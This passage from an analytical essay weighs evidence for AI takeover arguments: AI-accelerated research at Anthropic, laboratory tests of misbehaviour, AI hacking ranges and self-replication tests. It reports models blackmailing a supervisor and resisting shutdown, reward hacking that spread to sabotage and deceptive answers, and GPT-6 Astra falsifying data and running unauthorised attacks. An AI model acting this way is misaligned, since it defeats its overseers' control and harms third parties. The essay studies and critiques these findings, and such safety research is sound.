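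The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for faster AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed that threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented a borderline figure, but it doesn't show that the company was certain of a doubling and denied it.

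METR had made a broader criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February report, which was that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. The October findings fit that possibility, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

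Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". That report could narrow the range considerably if it separates the effect of AI from those of hiring and new training methods.

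### Code, "led" research and research interns

The figures that AI companies usually publish about automation seem more dramatic, partly because they measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared programs in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

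Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold rise is evidence about how much more productive researchers have become. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each line of code still required the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then be impossible, so either other work limits output less than this or the additional code is less valuable. If the code is as good as it was before 2025, as Kwa assumes, researchers are more than twice as productive in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reply to Kwa plausibly argues that the assumption may be wrong because, when code is easy to produce, a team tests many more ideas but may not find good ones any more often.

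Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development uses another measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. A further problem with any such share, raised in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, is that AI changes what work a company does. If people run 100 experiments a month and AI adds 100 minor ones that nobody would have bothered to run before, the AI's share goes from nothing to half, but the research may hardly have sped up.

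OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. OpenAI's next target, set for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can itself advance deep learning and alignment.

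Surveys give the highest figures. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive in October, about double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers very little weight, and has good reason to distrust such estimates. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save.

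The survey questions also measure different things. In METR's wider survey, the gains of 1.4 to 2 times were in the value of people's work, while the same 349 workers put their gain in speed at a median of three times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure applied to the whole company, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in return for every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

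Even if the answers were accurate and individuals worked 12 times as fast, the company could still gain much less. If AI made half of the steps in a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would go about 1.85 times as fast.

### One jump or a continuing acceleration

The most serious challenge to METR's interpretation comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who responded to the report in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The blogger noted that the best score on the ordinary Epoch index had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024. That change came mostly from OpenAI, which released its first reasoning models around then. These models were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, by about the same factor. If AI agents had set off a new acceleration, one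 might expect the industry's best score to have sped up a second time, but it didn't. Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

This would explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a new way of using compute can raise scores without total compute growing any faster. But the explanation works less well for the unreleased models of summer and autumn 2026, which METR thought made a lasting change in trend more plausible. METR could also examine the question more closely than outsiders can, because it saw figures for the compute used in each kind of training.

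dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's published scores in several ways. One version that fitted quite well had a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The writer's own guess was that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would be more worrying than a single step up because it would mean that progress was still speeding up. The writer also listed hiring as a possible cause and allowed that the whole pattern might be noise.

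Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, but it can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic makes up more of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company is growing any faster.

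Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models kept improving on public tests. If he is right, this is a more direct objection than any dispute about how steep the trends are, because an intelligence explosion needs AI that gets better at research, and higher scores on other tests don't guarantee that. However, his evidence concerns OpenAI and doesn't show whether Anthropic's research has sped up.

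### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

These measurements support the claim that AI can help improve AI. AI probably speeds up research substantially at one leading company, though the effect could be small. The measurements give much less support to the claim that this could quickly lead to superintelligence. If a company doubles its pace once and then stays at the new pace, its progress follows a faster exponential, but an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

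The next few models will help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic's scores continue along their new line through 2027, a single step up will seem the better explanation. If the line steepens again with each model while staff and compute grow no faster than before, that will be strong evidence that the models are causing it. It still wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because growth in researchers and chips would also have been contributing. Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if that growth stopped.

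Leading companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips to test whether AI progress can sustain itself. But a company could run a smaller test by fixing one research group's staff and compute for a year while giving the group each new model as it arrived. If the group's progress slowed, better AI would not be making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If its progress held steady or sped up, and similar groups elsewhere in the company had the same result, the loop of AI speeding up its own development would be self-sustaining or close to it. People outside the company would learn the result only if the company told them, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published assessment.

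## Laboratory tests of what models do when their goals are obstructed

Faster progress leads to a loss of control only if the AI it produces would act against people's wishes. Researchers test whether existing models do this by giving a model a task, adding an obstacle, and counting how often the model does something harmful to get past it. The obstacle may be a rule, a very hard problem or a plan to replace the model. Repeating the test without the obstacle, or with different instructions, helps show what caused the behaviour.

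### Blackmail in a simulated company

In the best-known of these tests, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to the emails of a fictional company. From them, the model could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

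Anthropic then ran a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), named after its term for an AI agent choosing a harmful act to reach its goal or avoid replacement. In a blog post of the same name, Willison notes that Anthropic tested 16 models to show that the problem wasn't limited to its own. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

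In these runs, the company planned to replace the model and had adopted aims that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Either condition alone led some models to misbehave. When Anthropic removed both, only two models, both Google's, still resorted to blackmail. Telling the models not to do such things made the misbehavior less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the experiments as stress tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that by Anthropic's own account the scenario left the model no other way to meet its goal. They conclude that the test shows models can produce such behaviour but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. That seems right, because the 96 per cent rate came from a story written to invite blackmail,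 although the comparison runs do show that the threat and the conflict of goals caused most of the blackmail.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and his eleven co-authors all worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous behaviour. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised the apes almost as their own children collected examples like this, but didn't calculate how often they would occur by chance.

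The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim had mostly learned that making lots of signs brought food or tickles, and his longest "sentence" was sixteen signs of begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. One fault is a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. Another fault is poorly chosen measures. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to alter the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study also counted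 unexpected moves as possible cheating, and these may just have been bad moves.

They also object to frightening cover stories. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two instructions. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then learned that another was better, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime.

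The comparison with an actor is a good reason not to infer a model's character from one test. It is less reassuring about agents, because a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends real threats. The role-play objection does change how often we should expect this to happen, since the danger then depends on which situations bring out the role, and ordinary work may seldom do so.

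### Experiments with shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a simpler conflict. It asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through told them that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. A model counted as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and continued to answer problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

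Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had been given a task and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. Palisade got more informative results by changing the instructions. A request to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction".

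Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why this happens, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if its next step was to request the problem that would trigger the shutdown. Trying to save its answers first counted as a failure.

| What the instructions said | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
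| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning comes | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, so keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown, which comes only after the task | 100% |

Each result comes from 1,000 runs. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or save its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that the behaviour came from unclear priorities, not a drive to survive. It sees the result as a sign that ambiguous orders can cause accidents, which is a real risk but a different one from that of an AI pursuing its own goals.

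BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication by a participant who had one week for the project. With Palisade's wording, o4-mini resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23 per cent. It never resisted with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's, though 100 runs without resistance are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed desire to stay on, but much weaker evidence against the thesis of instrumental convergence. That thesis predicts that a model will resist shutdown while it has work to finish and stop resisting when the work is done, which is what happened. A reader of Google DeepMind's post similarly argued that the models do see staying on as useful but currently give priority to explicit orders. He added that developers can forbid one such behaviour at a time but can't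 list them all in advance. One of the investigators replied that resisting because of a particular unfinished task doesn't show that training has given models a general habit of preserving themselves. Both points are sound, because the experiment supports the simple form of the thesis but doesn't establish the more worrying general habit.

Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: nothing harmful depended on whether the models stopped, the experiment used a single task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. The last is slightly overstated, because o4-mini also resisted in nearly a quarter of Palisade's runs when the request to accept shutdown was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

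Fortune (2026) reports that models in a newer University of California study acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect others, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". If this behaviour were common and robust, it would support Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would work together against people. But imitation is the simpler explanation, and it wouldn't necessarily produce an alliance that lasted beyond one scenario.

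### How learned cheating spreads

The blackmail and shutdown tests put a finished model in a tempting situation. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied how training might make a model more likely to misbehave. The researchers first trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew it could cheat on. As they expected, it learned to cheat, a behaviour known as reward hacking.

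At about the same point in training, the model began to do worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half the time it reasoned about giving a misleading answer, which a comparison model with ordinary training almost never did. Further training on harmless conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

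The researchers then repeated the training, but this time told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The most likely explanation is that models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to behave badly in other ways too, so a model that learns to cheat against the rules also picks up some of that other bad behaviour. Permission would make this much less likely, because the cheating would no longer break the rules.

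This is the most direct experimental support for Christiano's worry that rewarding high scores could produce models that work against their developers. It also complicates his account, because two models that were equally good at getting undeserved scores behaved very differently elsewhere. The researchers made cheating unusually likely by supplying the documents and choosing the tasks, so the 12 per cent can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training has this effect.

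### Tests of 2026 models

The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes several tests in which something blocked the model's way. In one, OpenAI counted how often a model doing office work looked for a way round a barrier, such as being refused access. In another, OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises, planted an easier target nearby that was not part of the exercise, and counted how often the model attacked that target. OpenAI also placed the models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and counted unintended results, such as unauthorised payments.

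Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task on AI welfare and checked whether they falsified the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained how false data would harm the welfare of models, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

Astra looked worse in AISI's test, which simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports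 rates of 29.2 per cent for Astra, 6.3 per cent for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round a barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended results in workplace software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified research data | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack outside the exercise | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

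As in the shutdown experiments, the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In an early version of AISI's test, which OpenAI describes, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Some of the attacks may therefore reflect a generous reading of vague instructions, though a person would not usually take an automatic reply as permission to break into a stranger's computer.

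Even at a rate of 2 in 500, a developer running a thousand equally tempting exercises a day would see about four such attacks. Most work is much less tempting, though. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, it flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73.

### Whether the rates have risen or fallen

There is no clear overall trend since 2025. The blackmail rate of 96 per cent in 2025 and the attack rate of 29.2 per cent in 2026 come from different situations, so the lower figure doesn't show an improvement. In the five cases where testers gave Sol and Astra the same test, the newer model did much better in four and much worse in one. Ordinary cheating also continues. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

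OpenAI's training may explain part of the difference. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in many kinds of task, and the effect seems to have carried over to the planted targets, which OpenAI says it did not train on directly. The effect may have carried over less well to AISI's simulation, where the attack was longer and each step looked less like cheating on an exercise.

Differences in skill may explain some of the rest. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish propensity, a model's tendency to attempt something, from capability, its ability to succeed. A count of completed attacks reflects both. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a separate test of hacking skill, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Sol might therefore have been nearly as willing as Astra to attack outside targets but less able to finish.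 Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity of other kinds. Still, whether a model does more damage because it is more willing or more able makes little difference to the people harmed.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and both AISI and Apollo gave this as a reason to be cautious about their results.

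### Lasting goals and superhuman ability

A takeover would require AI systems that keep working towards the same goal across many tasks, and probably across many copies, for months or years. Each of these tests covers one scenario, and a model can behave badly in it without having a goal that lasts beyond it. To test for lasting goals, researchers would put the same model in many unrelated situations, with different instructions, and check whether its actions kept serving one goal that nobody had given it. The shutdown experiments are some evidence against lasting goals, since a sentence or two of instruction changed the models' behaviour. MacDiarmid's cheating model comes closer to showing them, because it misbehaved in unrelated tests. But this could reflect a general tendency to behave badly rather than a plan, since the different acts did not clearly serve a common purpose.

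The tests also can't show how a superhuman AI would behave. Their designers have to think of a harmful option before they can count how often a model takes it, and a superhuman AI could find options that no designer had imagined. Even for today's models, designers have based tests on past failures. OpenAI developed its planted targets after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and AISI based its simulation on attacks that other models had carried out on real software. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers how to find failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

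## What an AI could reach through connected machines and through people

An AI with a lasting goal and superhuman ability would still need some way to act outside its data centre. The third of the five claims is that connected machines and persuadable people would provide one. To turn a valve, for example, the AI could send a command to the computer that controls it or persuade a person to turn it.

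### Twenty-two billion devices

The "internet of things" means connected devices other than ordinary phones and computers. Ericsson, which makes telecoms equipment, estimates that there were 22.3 billion such connections in 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion for 2031. The market research firm IoT Analytics gives a similar total, 21.1 billion devices at the end of 2025. Its count for 2024 was 18.5 billion, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025).

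Most of these devices would be of little use for seizing power. Transforma Insights, another research firm, expects the largest groups in 2035 to be stock-tracking devices, particularly electronic shelf labels, and audio and video equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. IoT Analytics classes 45 per cent of today's devices as enterprise connections, which would be about 9.5 billion, but we can infer little about what a device controls from the fact that a business owns it.

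Large numbers of consumer devices can do damage together. In October 2016, attackers used a network of hijacked cameras and routers, known as Mirai, to make Twitter, Netflix and other large websites unreachable for much of a day in parts of the United States and Europe. But such devices can't host a leading AI model. A model made of a trillion numbers needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per number, far more than a thermostat has.

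Industrial control systems matter most for the argument. These are the computers that open valves, switch circuits and run motors in power stations, waterworks, railways and factories. Nobody publishes a reliable world total. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 145,000 industrial control services exposed to the internet in 2024, or roughly one for every 150,000 connections in Ericsson's count. That figure leaves out many systems that an attacker could reach through their owners' office networks, which connect to the internet.

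### What software has already broken

Five well-documented cases show roughly how much physical disruption software can cause, and for how long. Four were attacks and the fifth was an accident.

| Event | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran | Months, until Iran replaced them |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without electricity | Up to 6 hours |
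| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies worldwide, with about $10 billion in damage | About ten days at the shipping company Maersk |
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to days, with most back within a week |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants | A short turbine outage, with no loss of heat to homes |

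Stuxnet was a malicious program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed roughly a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant with no internet connection, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. It also infected about 100,000 other computers but did almost no physical damage elsewhere, because its makers had designed it for the equipment at Natanz.

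In Ukraine, attackers cut the power supplied by three regional electricity companies. Engineers drove to the substations and turned it back on by hand, but more than two months later the control centres still weren't fully working.

The NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff kept about 80 per cent of the usual shipping volume moving, largely without computers. Luckily, one intact copy of the data they needed to rebuild the network survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before NotPetya could reach it.

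The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million computers in airlines, hospitals and banks had already been disabled. These were less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines, yet Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time.

The Polish attack came during frost and snowstorms just before New Year. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) says that 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped. At a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy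 Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents. Operators responded fast enough that nobody lost heating, but investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

These cases support the claim that software can break machines and cut off electricity, but people recovered, usually within hours or days. That record may understate the danger from a superintelligent AI, because the repair crews in Ukraine had working phones and vehicles, and nobody attacked them again the next morning. An AI that struck many countries at once and kept striking would leave repair crews with less help.

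Disrupting only part of a system can cause a large failure. On 28 April 2025, voltages on the Spanish grid rose out of control, and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, and operators had restored both countries' transmission grids by early the next morning.

But all these attacks did damage by stopping or destroying something. None of the attackers took over a power grid and ran it for their own purposes, which is closer to what an AI takeover would need. An AI that shut down the world's electricity would also shut itself down, unless it had secured its own supply.

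### What limits the damage

The oldest protection for control systems is to keep them off the internet. Stuxnet showed that a determined attacker can reach them even then, and companies are connecting more of them anyway because monitoring and operating equipment remotely saves money. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of energy systems that were never meant to go online. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers came in through a private network that was supposed to keep outsiders out, and CERT Polska found that the same weakness was common in Poland.

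Ukraine avoided a longer blackout by operating its grid manually, which requires people who know the equipment and can get to it. The Polish substations that attackers damaged were of a kind that operators usually run remotely, with no staff on site. A company that automates such work saves wages every year but notices only in an emergency that it no longer has people who can run the equipment by hand.

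Plants also use control systems of different makes and ages, arranged in different ways, so an attack that works on one plant may do nothing to the next. This made Stuxnet harmless almost everywhere outside Natanz. But the variety protects plants because adapting an attack to each one takes expensive expert labour, and cheap AI labour would weaken that protection. The attackers in Poland had already damaged devices from several manufacturers on the same day. Office computers vary much less, which is why one bad update could stop so many.

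Some safety devices are not controlled by computers. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the control room's software sends. Many plants now also have electronic safety systems, which attackers can reach. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They apparently made a mistake, and the system shut the plant down, which led to their discovery. A plant is safer if at least one of its last defences has no software.

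Nuclear weapons would probably be the hardest target for an AI that relied on hacking. Governments keep their launch systems apart from public networks and require several people to take part in a launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019, but as it modernises, it loses whatever protection such old equipment gave.

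False information may be a more serious danger than an unauthorised launch. In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and identified the alarm as false within minutes. An AI trying to start a nuclear war this way would have to falsify the data from several independent sources at once, or deceive the people who compare them.

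### What AI can do on a test network

The UK's AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with a target inside. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

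A second range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt barely tested its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range a month later.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
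|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones could be chance, but chance can't explain the results on Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and that its designers planted no route to the target. GPT-5.6 Sol never passed this test of hacking skill. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC had reviewed the design without finding a complete way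 through, and that AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026.

The newer model was also much faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing per successful run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks later, needed 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, attacking a thousand such networks would cost about $168,000, which is less than many companies pay a security expert in a year.

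Zero Energy is still an easier target than a defended company. Its network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and no security team was watching. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

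That fairly describes the models' skill at finding a way through a network, but they might do worse against a company whose staff can see an intrusion and cut it off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. So the tests make it likely that AI could break into many ordinary organisations, but they provide much less evidence about the best-protected ones.

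Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular gives models goals to achieve on real software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

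The evidence on industrial equipment comes mostly from companies that sell protection for it. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. In one, they got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models tested by the security firm Frenos produced workable plans for attacking simulated water and power systems in about 90 per cent of attempts. But some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, and Frenos stressed that the models hadn't shown they could carry out the attacks alone. The same article describes a real case from January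 2026, in which attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and found its monitoring screens but failed to get into the controls.

### Copying itself to other computers

An AI would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to computers outside the company running it. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills this would require: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, getting the copy to run, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten tries at a task, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

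AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that models are improving at some of the skills they would need to evade human control. According to the Guardian's December 2025 article on the report, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time in tests of self-replication. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

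An AI could do well at each separate skill and still fail at the whole task. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again, though each failed attempt might alert someone. A copy of a leading model would also need many advanced chips, and the owners of such chips tend to notice unauthorised use. Smaller models could hide more easily but would be less capable.

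### Whether defenders benefit as much

The skills that help an attacker find a weakness in a system also help the system's owner fix it. AISI used several models to search its own live systems, then repaired the critical flaws it found, which nobody had known about. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that British government teams also used models to check public government code and recorded 407 security findings. Defenders have some natural advantages. They can read their own source code and test a system before connecting it, and AI companies can give them a new model before anyone else gets it.

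But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to confirm it and repair it without breaking anything. AISI's method of searching source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, so experienced engineers had to check the results. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. That is difficult in an office and often impossible in a power station, where old equipment may be hard to update at all. Faster AI therefore helps attackers most against equipment like this, which matters most to this argument.

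Attackers appear to be making good use of AI so far. In the year to August 2026, according to ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also reports that organisations told the NCSC about more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may be because victims have become better at recognising when attackers use AI.

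Safeguards on commercial models also provide protection, but they don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a July 2026 comparison, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. Haigh expects them to match the Zero Energy results during 2027. He also thinks such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

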